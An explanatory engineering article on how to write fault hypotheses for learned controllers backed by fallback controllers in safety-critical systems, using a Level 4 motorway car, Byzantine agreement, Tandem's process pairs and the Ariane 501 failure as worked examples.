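# Fault assumptions and fallback safety for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

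## Learned controllers, fallbacks and the vocabulary of faults

A learned controller is a program that controls a machine by rules learned from data rather than written by an engineer. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match recorded examples or score well in simulation. In behavioural cloning, for example, the model learns to imitate an expert's recorded actions. Learned controllers can outperform hand-designed ones, but they also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. In a safety-critical system, where a malfunction can kill people, engineers therefore often pair the learned controller (the primary) with a simpler fallback controller that takes over when the primary goes wrong. Before anyone can design or judge such a pair, someone has to write down the fault hypothesis, which states the faults the pair must survive.

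### Why testing and proof rarely suffice

Serious accidents are too rare for test driving to be a good way to show that a learned controller is safe. Nvidia, which sells computers and software for automated cars, estimates about one death per million to ten million hours of human driving, and notes that automated cars are commonly required to be ten times safer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event in 10⁸ hours, a test fleet would have to drive for about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a single event. This would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night, and any retraining in the meantime would change the controller being tested. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre* reports that Nvidia also considers such road tests impracticable for any experimental fleet. Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion because it offers simulation tools as part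 of the remedy, but the calculation does not depend on Nvidia's view.

A mathematical proof would cover every situation, including those that no test car ever met. For hand-designed controllers, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that provably falls as the machine returns to its intended state. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such a function is not easy to find for a learned controller. It is also hard to specify what to prove, because safety requirements concern objects and distances, while the network's input consists of pixels, and nobody has a formula that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list model size and missing specifications among the obstacles to formal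 verification. They add that a proven property of a model is useful in practice only if someone connects it to the requirements of the whole machine. For automated driving, *The Safety Shell* (2023) surveyed designers' methods for preventing such shortcomings before a car goes on the road and found that none of them guarantees completeness.

Installing three copies of the same network and taking a vote doesn't help much either, because if one copy mistakes a white lorry for sky, the other two will too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that replication in general leaves a system vulnerable to design faults that all the copies share, and draws the usual conclusion that the backup should be different in kind from the controller.

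### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a design called Simplex for using a controller that nobody can verify. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis from Sha's group, dates the best-known statement of the idea to the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but short enough for engineers to prove correct. A second sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify. The two run in separate compartments of the computer so that the fast one cannot corrupt the slow one. A small verified routine lets the fast program reorder the items in the list but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program produces a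 correct answer before a timer expires, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system uses bubble sort. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

Unlike with sorting, there may be no quick test of whether a steering command is the right one. In Sha's approach, the system only has to check whether the machine, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe. The set of such states is called the recoverable set. The system accepts the complex controller's command if the machine would stay in that set, and rejects it if the command might lead out of it.

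Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle. The 777 is a precedent for backing up a complex controller, but not a learned one, since Boeing's engineers wrote both controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller trained by behavioural cloning under a Simplex arrangement for mobile robots. The paper reports that the arrangement kept the robot safe, including in runs with injected faults. It also notes that the simple controller's certified range limits what the complex controller can do, and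 that simple controllers tend to be cautious.

According to Sha, the guarantee holds only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault in the designers' assumed fault model. The last condition matters most, because a fault outside that model voids the guarantee.

### Fault, error, failure

In engineering, a fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the resulting wrong service, as seen from outside the unit.

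A car's computer might store the distance to the car in front as a whole number of metres. The true distance is 48 m. A stray particle from cosmic radiation strikes the memory chip (the fault) and flips the bit that stands for 64, so the stored distance becomes 112 m (the error). The planning software reads this number and outputs a path that closes the gap at full speed (the failure). If a new measurement overwrites the number before the planner reads it, the error causes no failure. The terms also depend on which level of the system is being described. The planner's failure is a fault within the car as a whole, and another part may still prevent it from making the car fail.

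Units also differ in how they fail. A unit that fails silently stops producing output, which its neighbours can detect fairly easily. Arbitrary failures, also called Byzantine, are much harder to guard against because the unit may produce any output, including plausible but wrong commands, or different commands to different receivers.

### Systems that may stop and systems that must go on

A fail-safe system goes quickly to a safe state when it detects a failure. A factory press that loses its controller, for example, can halt without hurting anyone. An aircraft in mid-flight cannot immediately reach a safe state, so its control system has to be fail-operational, which means that it continues to provide at least a minimal service after a failure. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) reviewed the automotive literature in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*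 and found that authors use these terms loosely. Some expect a fail-operational car to keep working normally after a failure, while others only expect it to keep enough function to reach a safe state. They also cite a remark by the real-time systems researcher Hermann Kopetz that the safe state belongs to the controlled object and not to the computer, so shutting down a computer while it is steering a car does not amount to reaching a safe state.

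The usual goal for an automated car after a failure is the minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing still, ideally on the hard shoulder. The drive to that state is the minimal risk manoeuvre. The word "minimal" is accurate, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in some danger.

### The motorway car

On the usual scale of driving automation, which Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* summarises from the US road safety agency, a Level 2 driver supervises all the time, and at Level 3 a person must be available to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its permitted area and conditions, so the person behind the wheel can read or sleep. If the car's computers went silent for two seconds at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway, it would cover 60 m with nobody steering, so it has to be fail-operational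 at least until it has stopped.

Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system that let drivers take their eyes off the road in limited motorway conditions, then retreated from it in Europe, partly because of the cost, according to Infobae's *Nvidia desarrollará autos sin conductor de nivel 4 con Mercedes-Benz* (2026). It now aims to reach Level 4 with Nvidia. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) describes a design in which a learned driving system runs in parallel with a classical one that keeps the car within safe limits. The partnership's latest announcement contains no independent safety results, according to Market Business News.

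Kopetz proposed a four-part arrangement for this kind of car. This account follows descriptions by Wilfried Steiner of the Austrian company TTTech, in TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, and by Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*.

- The primary drives the car in normal operation. In the motorway car it is the learned controller.
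- The monitor checks whether proposed paths are safe, using its own model of the surroundings.
- The fallback runs all the time and constantly proposes a path that brings the car to a stop.
- The decision unit passes on the commands of either the primary or the fallback. It consists of two identical, simple devices, so that the loss of one does not cut the connection to the brakes and the steering.

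The primary, the monitor and the fallback are each a fault containment region, a set of parts that a single fault can disable together and that designers assume fails independently of other such sets. If the object-recognition chip in the primary fails, the whole primary counts as faulty. These three large regions may fail arbitrarily. Each half of the decision unit is a smaller region with safeguards, such as pairs of processors that run in step and compare results, and designers assume that it can fail only by falling silent, that is, by producing no output.

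In a fault-free cycle, the primary sends a path and the matching steering, motor and brake commands to the monitor and to both halves of the decision unit. The fallback sends its stopping path to the same receivers. The decision unit sends the monitor a copy of what it received, and the monitor compares it with its own. This catches a faulty primary that sends a harmless path to the monitor and a dangerous one to the decision unit. The monitor then checks both paths against its picture of the road and reports that both are safe. The decision unit forwards the primary's commands, and the car continues at 30 m/s.

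Suppose that a broken-down lorry is in the lane 200 m ahead and the primary misclassifies it as a bridge over the road. The hardware works and the software runs as written, but the primary proposes to hold speed, which would bring the car to the lorry in under seven seconds. The monitor's own model contains an obstacle in the lane, so the monitor rejects this path and approves the fallback's, which brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 150 m and ten seconds to stop. Both halves of the decision unit then switch to the fallback. If one cycle lasts a tenth of a second, the car travels 3 m before it starts braking and stops about 47 m short of the lorry. (The distances and times are illustrative.) If the monitor had rejected both paths or produced no output, the car would have carried out a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance, which might not suit the road ahead.

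This arrangement resembles Sha's Simplex scheme, but its fallback and monitor are much more complex. A fallback that stops a car in traffic has to perceive lanes and other vehicles, and so does the monitor. Drago and colleagues class both as complex parts, like the primary, and consider only the decision unit simple enough for full verification. The car therefore cannot rely on the kind of proof that protects Sha's sorting system, where the fallback is bubble sort. It relies instead on the assumption that the primary and the monitor will not misread the same lorry at the same moment. Steiner's team used a computer to check every combination of failures in a model of Kopetz's design and found it safe. That is good evidence about the switching logic, but it cannot establish how often a real monitor makes the same mistakes as the primary.

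### Failure rates and the target

Engineers state how often a part fails as a rate per hour, λ. If the rate is constant, the probability that the part works for t hours without failure is R(t) = e^(−λt). *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, gives this formula. The factor of three in the test-fleet example comes from the same formula, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Because failure rates are small, engineers often measure them in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

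Steiner's target for a Level 4 car is that the whole driving system should fail no more than about once in 10⁸ hours (10 FIT), or roughly 11,000 years of continuous driving. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would have three or four failures a year. The target roughly fits what is known about human drivers. Human driving results in one death per million to ten million hours, and Steiner thinks designers should aim for a hundredfold improvement, which gives 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The comparison is loose, since not every system failure kills someone and a car can also cause a death without any failure in this sense.

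TTTech had a commercial stake in this when Steiner stated the target. TTTech Auto, then its subsidiary, analysed safety architectures for paying clients, and TrustMotion's *Fail-operational architecture for highly automated driving unveiled* presents components for such architectures that TTTech Auto developed with the chip maker Infineon. Kopetz is a named inventor on *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system* (Poledna, Helpa and colleagues, 2020), a patent that now belongs to TTTech Auto, and two of the five people who wrote the study by Drago and colleagues work there. There is also some wider support. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) reports that an industry working group found designs with a primary, a monitor and a fallback the most suitable for its reference case of automated driving, though the group named sufficient independence between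 the parts as a key difficulty.

Drago and colleagues assume 10⁻⁵ failures per hour (10,000 FIT) for each complex part and 10⁻⁶ (1,000 FIT) for each simple one, and describe these figures as preliminary estimates. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly one primary in ten would fail within 10,000 hours of driving, while a system that met Steiner's target would fail in one car out of ten thousand over the same period. At that rate, a single complex part fails a thousand times as often as the target allows, so the system has to rely on redundancy to meet it.

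## Writing down which faults must be tolerated

No system can tolerate an unlimited number of hardware faults (Reghenzani et al., 2023), and the same is true of other kinds of faults, so designers have to decide which faults, and how many, a system must tolerate. In *On the Fault Hypothesis for a Safety-Critical Real-Time System*, Kopetz (2006) describes a design process that begins with writing down these faults as a fault hypothesis. Designers then choose an architecture that tolerates them, build and validate it, and finally check by experiment that the assumptions match reality.

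Without a written fault hypothesis, designers don't know which faults their safeguards must handle, and assessors don't know what to test. Yet ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, has no guideline for writing one, according to *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021), a TU Wien thesis supervised by Steiner.

*The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) lists what to write down: the unit that fails, the ways it can fail, how often it fails in each way, how and how fast the rest of the system detects the failure, and how long recovery takes. The time-triggered architecture is a design for networks of computers that share a clock and send messages in fixed time slots.

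### The unit that fails

The unit of failure is the fault containment region. To define one, an engineer lists the parts and identifies what they share. Kopetz warns in particular about shared hardware, power supplies, oscillators, earthing and timing sources. Parts that share any of these belong in the same region. Parts that must survive local damage, such as a fire or a leak, must also be some distance apart.

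Suppose the motorway car's primary and fallback sit in separate boxes but draw power from one battery. A short circuit in the battery shuts down both, so for this fault they form a single region and the car has no fallback. A second battery with its own wiring would put them in separate regions.

Even when regions are well separated, a fault in one can affect another through messages. If the primary sends the fallback a corrupted distance, the fallback has wrong information about the road even though its hardware works. A device therefore has to check the messages, and Kopetz requires it to be in a different region from the sender, because a fault that corrupts the sender's output may also disable a checker in the same region.

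Kopetz counts a whole chip as one region, even though modern chips often contain several processors. These processors sit within a few millimetres of each other on the same piece of silicon, come from the same production process and masks, and usually share power, earth and clock. Designers can remove some of these dependencies but not all. Kopetz therefore assumes that a chip can fail arbitrarily, and rejects the idea of an independent error detector on the same chip.

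TrustMotion suggests lock-step processors for the decision unit in the motorway car. If both processors of a pair share a chip, Kopetz's 2004 rule doesn't allow the designers to assume that the pair will fail only by falling silent. They would have to use separate chips or produce strong evidence for an exception.

Software regions need to be drawn separately from hardware regions. Schorn divides the same driving computer twice, once by hardware and once by software. Two boxes with separate power supplies are two hardware regions. But if both run the same operating system, a bug in it can disable both, so the operating system forms one software region spanning both boxes.

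### How units fail, and how many it takes

The number of units that a system needs depends heavily on how they fail. For k simultaneous faults, Kopetz gives three numbers:

| Assumption about a faulty unit | Units needed | For k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It falls silent | k + 1 | 2 |
| Units are synchronised, and a majority can outvote wrong outputs | 2k + 1 | 3 |
| None (it may fail arbitrarily) | 3k + 1 | 4 |

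If faulty units only fall silent, any output that arrives is correct, so one surviving unit is enough. If they can produce wrong outputs, the correct units must outnumber them, so k faulty units require k + 1 correct ones. Kopetz calls this intermediate case "synchronized". Receivers use a common clock to identify which outputs belong to the same round, so that they can compare them. Voting also requires all receivers to see the same outputs, a condition that an arbitrary failure can violate.

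Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty one if it can send different information to the other two. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough. The following example adapts one from Imperial College London lecture notes, with computers in place of generals.

Computer A sends an order, "brake" or "hold speed", to B and C. B and C then send each other the order they received. Healthy receivers must always act alike, and if A is healthy, they must follow its order.

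- In one case, C is faulty. A sends "brake" to both, but C reports to B that A sent "hold".
- In the other case, A is faulty. It sends "brake" to B and "hold" to C, and C truthfully reports "hold" to B.

B receives the same two messages in both cases: "brake" from A and "hold" from C. When C is faulty, B must brake, because A is healthy. B can't tell the two cases apart, so it also brakes when A is faulty. In that case, C receives "hold" from A and a report of "brake" from B. By the same reasoning, C must follow A, so it holds speed. The two healthy computers then do opposite things. No rule can prevent this, because the messages don't contain enough information to identify the faulty computer.

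A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each receive an order from A, report it to the other two and follow the majority of the three values they hold. If D is faulty, B and C still have two "brake" messages each and both brake. If A is faulty and sends "brake", "brake" and "hold", all three receivers hold the same set of values and all brake. Lamport, Shostak and Pease show in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that, with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the participants are non-faulty. According to Pease and colleagues, digital signatures reduce the number of computers needed to tolerate k faulty ones to 2k + 1. With signatures, C could not invent an order from A, and if C showed B a genuine "hold" signed by A, B would have proof that A had sent contradictory orders.

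A broken computer can in effect send different orders to different receivers while transmitting only one message. Kopetz describes a failure of this kind, which researchers have observed in experiments. In a brake-by-wire car, messages to the wheels replace the hydraulic link. Suppose the specification requires each wheel to accept a message up to 100 microseconds after the start of a time slot. Real receivers are slightly more tolerant than required, each by a different amount. The left wheels accept messages up to 108 microseconds and the right wheels up to 103 (the numbers are invented). If a faulty sender transmits the brake command at 105 microseconds, the left wheels brake, the right wheels don't, and the car turns. All four receivers meet their specification, so testing them one by one would find nothing wrong.

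Full protection against arbitrary failures takes a lot of resources. Harvard's *PBFT*, a course page about a protocol for computer servers, notes that engineers usually prefer a narrower remedy if one exists for the failure in question. The central guardian is such a remedy for badly timed messages. It is an independent device in the communication channel that stores the times at which each unit may send. Pfeifer and von Henke, in *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, explain that the underlying protocol relies on a rather optimistic fault hypothesis, and that the guardian converts arbitrary failures into ones that this hypothesis covers. In the brake example, the guardian would block the late message for all four wheels.

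The motorway car avoids the need for a fourth complex computer by having the decision unit make the choice, so its primary, monitor and fallback don't have to agree among themselves. This works only if both halves of the decision unit fail silently.

### How often, and how far to trust the assumptions

Kopetz reports experiments on how often failing units fall silent. Over more than ten years, researchers in several European projects injected millions of faults into hardware and chip models, using software, alpha particles and disturbances at chip pins. Without an error detector, there were about 50 silent failures for each non-silent one. With a local guardian, the ratio was about 1000 to 1. With an independent central guardian, the researchers had seen no non-silent failures by 2004.

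These ratios are order-of-magnitude figures, and they concern timing errors. A guardian can block a late message, but it cannot detect that a punctual one would steer the car into a lorry. The ratios are therefore no evidence that the content of a learned controller's messages is safe.

His failure rates are equally rough. They appear below beside the values that Schorn used in a reliability model 17 years later.

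| Kind of failure | Kopetz, 2004 | Schorn, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | below 100 FIT, from field data on cars | 1,000 FIT |
| Transient, silent | below 1,000,000 FIT, from neutron bombardment and aerospace | 100,000 FIT for all transient failures |
| Transient, not silent | below 10,000 FIT, from fault injection | included above |
| Both units from one cause | not given | 100 FIT |

Schorn's figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and they cover software as well as hardware. Like the estimates by Drago and colleagues, they can't be used to confirm or correct Kopetz's. Kopetz expected transient failures to become more common, and suspected that more than half of them come from chips with intermittent physical defects. If he is right, a workshop could use a rising rate of transient failures as a sign to replace a chip before it fails permanently.

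Assumption coverage is the extent to which the fault hypothesis holds in reality. In calculations, it is usually the probability that a fault stays within the assumed limits. Kopetz points out that assumption coverage limits the dependability of even a perfect fault-tolerant system.

Suppose a unit has transient failures at Kopetz's upper bound of one in 1,000 hours, and the design tolerates only silent failures. With 50 silent failures for each non-silent one, the unit would bring the system down about 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. At 1,000 to 1, the rate would be about 10⁻⁶, still a hundred times Steiner's target of 10⁻⁸. To meet the target, at least 99,999 in 100,000 failures would have to be silent.

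Schorn's model leads to a similar conclusion. It contains two units, either of which can run the system, and assumes a coverage of 90%. If transient faults take an hour on average to repair, the pair runs for an average of about 46,000 hours before it fails, compared with about 9,900 hours for a single unit with the same rates. Repairing ten times faster adds only 27 hours because, with these inputs, about nine in ten system failures come from transient faults outside the assumptions, which faster repair does not prevent. Raising the coverage to 99% would extend the average to roughly 250,000 hours. At these failure rates, even two units with 99% coverage fall far short of the 10⁹ hours that Schorn gives as the requirement.

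### Detection and recovery

Schorn built a prototype from two identical automotive computers that exchanged a counter value, called a heartbeat, every 10 milliseconds. After two missing heartbeats, the standby computer took over. He calculated from the program schedule that the takeover would take between 51.5 and 71.4 milliseconds. When he cut the power to the active computer, the gap in output lasted 60.4 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 m/s would travel about two metres in the worst case. Switching after one missing heartbeat would be faster, but a single lost message could trigger an unnecessary switch.

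This figure is useful for the detection entry, but it applies to a fault that is easy to detect. The prototype's computers sent random numbers instead of driving commands, and unplugging one tests only whether the system notices that a computer has stopped sending. A learned primary controller that misreads the road still sends heartbeats on time, so the test doesn't cover that fault.

For a wrong path, detection depends on the monitor, and the time allowed depends on the traffic. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), detection and response together must take less time than a detected hazard takes to become unrecoverable. In the earlier example, the lorry was 200 m ahead and the fallback needed 150 m to stop. At 30 m/s, the remaining 50 m leave the monitor, the decision unit and the brakes about 1.7 seconds. If the lorry first becomes visible at 160 m, they have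 a third of a second. A fault hypothesis that specifies detection "within one second" would be adequate only in the first case, so the entry needs a worst case, including how far the sensors can see.

The list of tolerated faults also needs to include faults in the monitor itself. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for high-speed autonomous racing cars, notes that a failed monitor may not detect a fault. It also explains that faulty sensor data can cause a perception failure and then unsafe driving, so its monitors check the data as well as the car's behaviour.

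Recovery takes longer than the fault. A particle strike is over almost at once, but the wrong number it leaves in memory can persist and distort later calculations. Kopetz's remedy is to keep copies of the stored state in several units, which vote on it regularly so that the majority overwrites a corrupted copy. His hypothesis for the time-triggered architecture is that the system recovers from a single failure within two communication rounds. A round is the time it takes for every unit to have its turn to send.

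The entry should also state what happens to the faulty unit in the meantime. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) distinguishes regions that are correct, faulty, faulty but passivated, and faulty and out of control. A passivated region no longer harms the rest of the system. For the motorway car, it is important to passivate a faulty primary quickly, but repairing it can wait until the car has stopped.

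### What to do when the hypothesis is wrong

However carefully engineers write a fault hypothesis, something outside it will eventually happen, so Kopetz asks for a second one. His Fault Hypothesis I lists the faults that the system must tolerate without any effect on its essential services, such as the arbitrary failure of one chip. Fault Hypothesis II lists rarer events in which the system may lose its normal service but should still do something sensible. His example is a massive disturbance that knocks out all communication and more than one computer for a limited time. Kopetz calls the last-resort strategy for such events "never give up".

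Schorn proposes a fallback for cars that relies on the vehicle control unit, which passes commands to the steering and the brakes. If this unit receives no data from the driving computer, or if the data persistently fail an integrity check, it brakes and holds the last steering angle it received. Schorn rejects restarting the driving computer because that would take too long.

On a straight road this is reasonable. If the road starts to bend just as the data stop, how far the car drifts from its lane depends on how hard it brakes. In an illustrative case, a car braking from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² needs 150 m to stop, and on a bend with a radius of 1,000 m it would end up about 11 m to the side of its lane. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 56 m and reduce the deviation to about 1.6 m, but the driver behind would have less time to react. The path that Kopetz's arrangement stores in advance is better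 because it can include the bend, although it doesn't account for anything that appears after the car stored it.

A last resort also needs a trigger, which for Schorn's emergency braking is missing or damaged data. If the primary and the monitor both misclassify the lorry as a bridge, the data still arrive on time and pass every integrity check, so the braking never starts. The vehicle control unit must also survive the event, so Fault Hypothesis II must include its power supply and its connection to the brakes.

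### Three hypotheses for one driving computer

Schorn wrote fault hypotheses for three possible designs of the same driving computer. The first is the Simplex scheme. The second, called 1oo2D ("one out of two with diagnostics"), has two equal units, each with diagnostics that should silence it when it fails. The third, a hybrid, pairs a primary system that should fail silently with a limp-home system that has fewer functions.

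| | Simplex | 1oo2D | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes over | A simple base controller | An equal second unit | A limp-home system |
| Where the switch is made | In a decision module beside the base controller | Between the two units, through heartbeats | In the vehicle control unit, which uses the primary's data as long as they arrive |
| What Schorn assumes to be free of faults | The base controller, the decision module, their power supply and the shared platform software | The operating system and platform software | The operating system and platform software |
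| His verdict | Unsuitable for automated driving unless the decision module is itself redundant | Capable of Level 3 and above, with doubts about the shared software | The same, but with less time to drive on after a fault |

All three hypotheses assume one fault at a time and leave multiple simultaneous faults, which are considered rare, to the last-resort strategy. Schorn considers the assumption of a fault-free decision module invalid in practice and that of a fault-free operating system unrealistic. He suggests using different operating systems in the two units, which would turn one software region into two.

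Schorn's assumptions about hardware are more optimistic than Kopetz's. In his fault lists, the main controllers can fail only by going silent ("no result on all interfaces"), whereas Kopetz assumes a faulty chip could do anything. For software, Schorn also includes wrong output, but only if the receiver can detect it. A misread lorry is therefore included only if the receiver's check can catch it, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how good that check must be.

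The designs run differently written perception programs side by side, and he also assumes that healthy ones produce exactly the same output from the same input. That would be hard to defend for learned controllers, because two separately trained networks would almost never agree exactly. Their position estimates for the same lorry might differ by half a metre without either network being faulty, so a checker needs a tolerance, and someone has to justify how wide it is.

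His safety goals do address perception. One allows object recognition to miss objects in at most three frames per second. To meet it, he proposes developing the software and its hardware to the strictest automotive safety level. That is sensible for finding coding errors, but a carefully written program can still run a network that has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry.

### The hypothesis for the motorway car

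The table below fills in Kopetz's entries for the running example and adds the number of faults and the last resort. The figures come from the sources and examples above and are starting points for a designer. Frequency is the hardest entry to fill in for a learned primary, because its errors depend on what the car encounters and so have no simple hourly rate.

| Entry | Motorway car | Is it hard to fill for the learned primary? |
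|---|---|---|
| Unit of failure | The primary, the monitor, the fallback and each half of the decision unit are separate regions, each with its own chips, power supply and clock | **Partly.** Engineers can separate the electronics, but two networks with similar training data may make the same mistake |
| Failure modes | The primary, the monitor and the fallback may fail arbitrarily. Each half of the decision unit may only fall silent | **No.** "Arbitrary" already includes a plausible but dangerous path |
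| Frequency | 10,000 FIT for each complex region and 1,000 FIT for each half of the decision unit, as provisional figures | **Yes.** These figures don't establish how often the model misreads a road |
| Detection | Silence: within about 70 milliseconds. Dangerous path: within one cycle of 0.1 seconds after the monitor's sensors can see the hazard | **Yes.** The monitor has to recognise what the primary missed |
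| Recovery | The fallback stops the car, and the primary stays passivated until then | **Yes.** A restart clears a corrupted memory, but it reloads the same model, which would misread the same lorry again |
| Number of faults | One faulty region at a time | **Partly.** One unusual scene can mislead several regions at once |
| Last resort | If no approved path arrives, the car follows a stored stopping path | **Yes.** Nothing triggers it if the monitor approves a dangerous path |

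## How hardware, software and learned-model faults differ

Under the fault hypothesis for the motorway car, the primary may fail arbitrarily, which includes any wrong output, whatever its cause. Designers still need to know the cause, because it determines whether a second copy of the faulty part would help and whether they may use an hourly rate for the fault in a calculation.

Hardware, software and learned-model faults can all produce the same outward behaviour. If the primary controller holds its speed towards the broken-down lorry, a particle may have flipped a bit in the stored distance, a programmer may have written code that mishandles stationary objects, or the network may have mistaken the lorry for a bridge while the chip and the code worked correctly.

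Engineers can often tell the cases apart by replaying the recorded sensor data on a healthy copy of the computer. If the copy gets the distance right, the original probably had a hardware fault, although some software bugs also disappear on a second run. If the copy makes the same mistake, engineers look for code that departs from its specification or for an error in the specification. If they find neither and the network still outputs "bridge", the error is in the learned model.

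| | Random hardware fault | Systematic software fault | Learned-model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wear, a weak component or radiation | A mistake in the requirements, design or code | The model learned a rule that does not hold in this situation |
| Trigger | Time and physical stress | A particular input, stored state or timing | Often a scene unlike the training data |
| Repeatability | Permanent faults persist, transient ones usually don't recur | Some bugs recur on every run, others depend on timing | The same picture gives the same error, but a slightly different one may not |
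| Effect of copying | A separate copy usually keeps working | An identical copy fails too, unless the bug depends on timing | An identical copy makes the same error on the same input |
| Detection | Comparing copies, checksums, heartbeats | Reviews, tests and plausibility checks | A monitor with other sensors or a different model |
| Repair | Restart or replace the part | Correct the code and retest it | Add data, retrain and retest the whole model |
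| Hourly rate | Yes, from field data and stress tests | Disputed | Only for one model version and stated driving conditions |

### Bugs that disappear on a second run

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray analysed failures of the fault-tolerant computers that his employer, Tandem, built for customers such as banks. He found that administration and software were the main contributors. By then Tandem's hardware could survive most of its own faults.

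Gray divided software bugs into two kinds. A Bohrbug, which he named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, occurs every time the program meets the same conditions. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to vanish when someone tries to observe it. The lecture notes *Can we build FT software?* express this distinction as the probability that a program that has just failed will succeed if it tries again, which is close to zero for a Bohrbug.

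Both kinds could occur in the motorway car. If the planner divides the gap to the car in front by the closing speed, it crashes whenever the closing speed is zero. That is a Bohrbug, and every copy of the planner crashes on the same input. A Heisenbug might occur when the camera software updates a stored distance while the planner is reading it, so the planner gets half of the old number and half of the new one. A second computer running the same code would probably read the number a few microseconds earlier or later and get the correct value.

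Tandem used this difference in its process pairs. One process does the work and regularly sends its state to a backup on another processor. If the first process fails, the backup continues from the last state it received. Transactions undo any half-finished work, so the backup starts from consistent data. Both processes run the same program, but the backup usually succeeds because the timing and order of messages have changed. Gray examined 132 software faults in the logs of a program that manages print jobs, and only one was a Bohrbug.

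That ratio doesn't carry over to a car. Testing had presumably removed most of the reproducible bugs before Tandem's customers ran the program, and a print job rarely involves a situation that earlier jobs didn't. A print job can also wait for another attempt, whereas the motorway car had at most 1.7 seconds to respond to the lorry. Gray's result justifies treating timing bugs somewhat like transient hardware faults when deciding whether to install a second copy, but a second copy gives no protection against a bug that depends on the road.

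### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 m. Its guidance relied on two inertial reference systems, which measure its movement and orientation. They had identical hardware and software, and one was on standby in case the other failed. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket behaved normally for 36 seconds, until both systems failed.

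The systems ran an alignment function inherited from Ariane 4. It calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The programmers had protected similar conversions in the same code but not this one. The conversion raised an error, and the processor shut down its inertial reference system, as specified. According to BTW Media, the two units failed about one data cycle apart. The standby failed first, so the rocket had no backup when the active unit failed.

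The alignment function served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers kept it running because Ariane 4 had once needed it, and they left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial systems.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. The rule is reasonable under that assumption, because a processor that raises an unexpected error has probably broken and its twin is probably healthy, so the safest response is to turn the broken one off. When the fault is a Bohrbug, the same rule turns off every healthy processor in the system, as it did on Flight 501 because of a number that was not needed.

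According to Kopetz's table in the previous section, two units are enough to tolerate one fault if faulty units only fall silent. Ariane had two units, but both ran the same faulty software. The active unit also did not fall silent when it failed. It sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data and used to swing the engine nozzles.

### What nuclear plants have recorded

Nuclear plants are a good source of evidence on faults shared by identical copies. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) notes that most redundant digital designs in nuclear plants use similar platforms or software. US operators must also report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho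 National Laboratory reviewed these reports.

A search of 1,580 event reports from 2016 to 2023 found 43 confirmed events that involved digital instrumentation or control. Of these, 23 were hardware failures and 20 were software failures. Design and modelling errors accounted for 45% of the software failures, while wrong logic settings and wrong configuration values accounted for 25% each. A larger industry database, which also includes less serious events, held 636 candidate events from 1997 to 2023. Hardware was involved in 489 of them and software in 178, including 31 that involved both.

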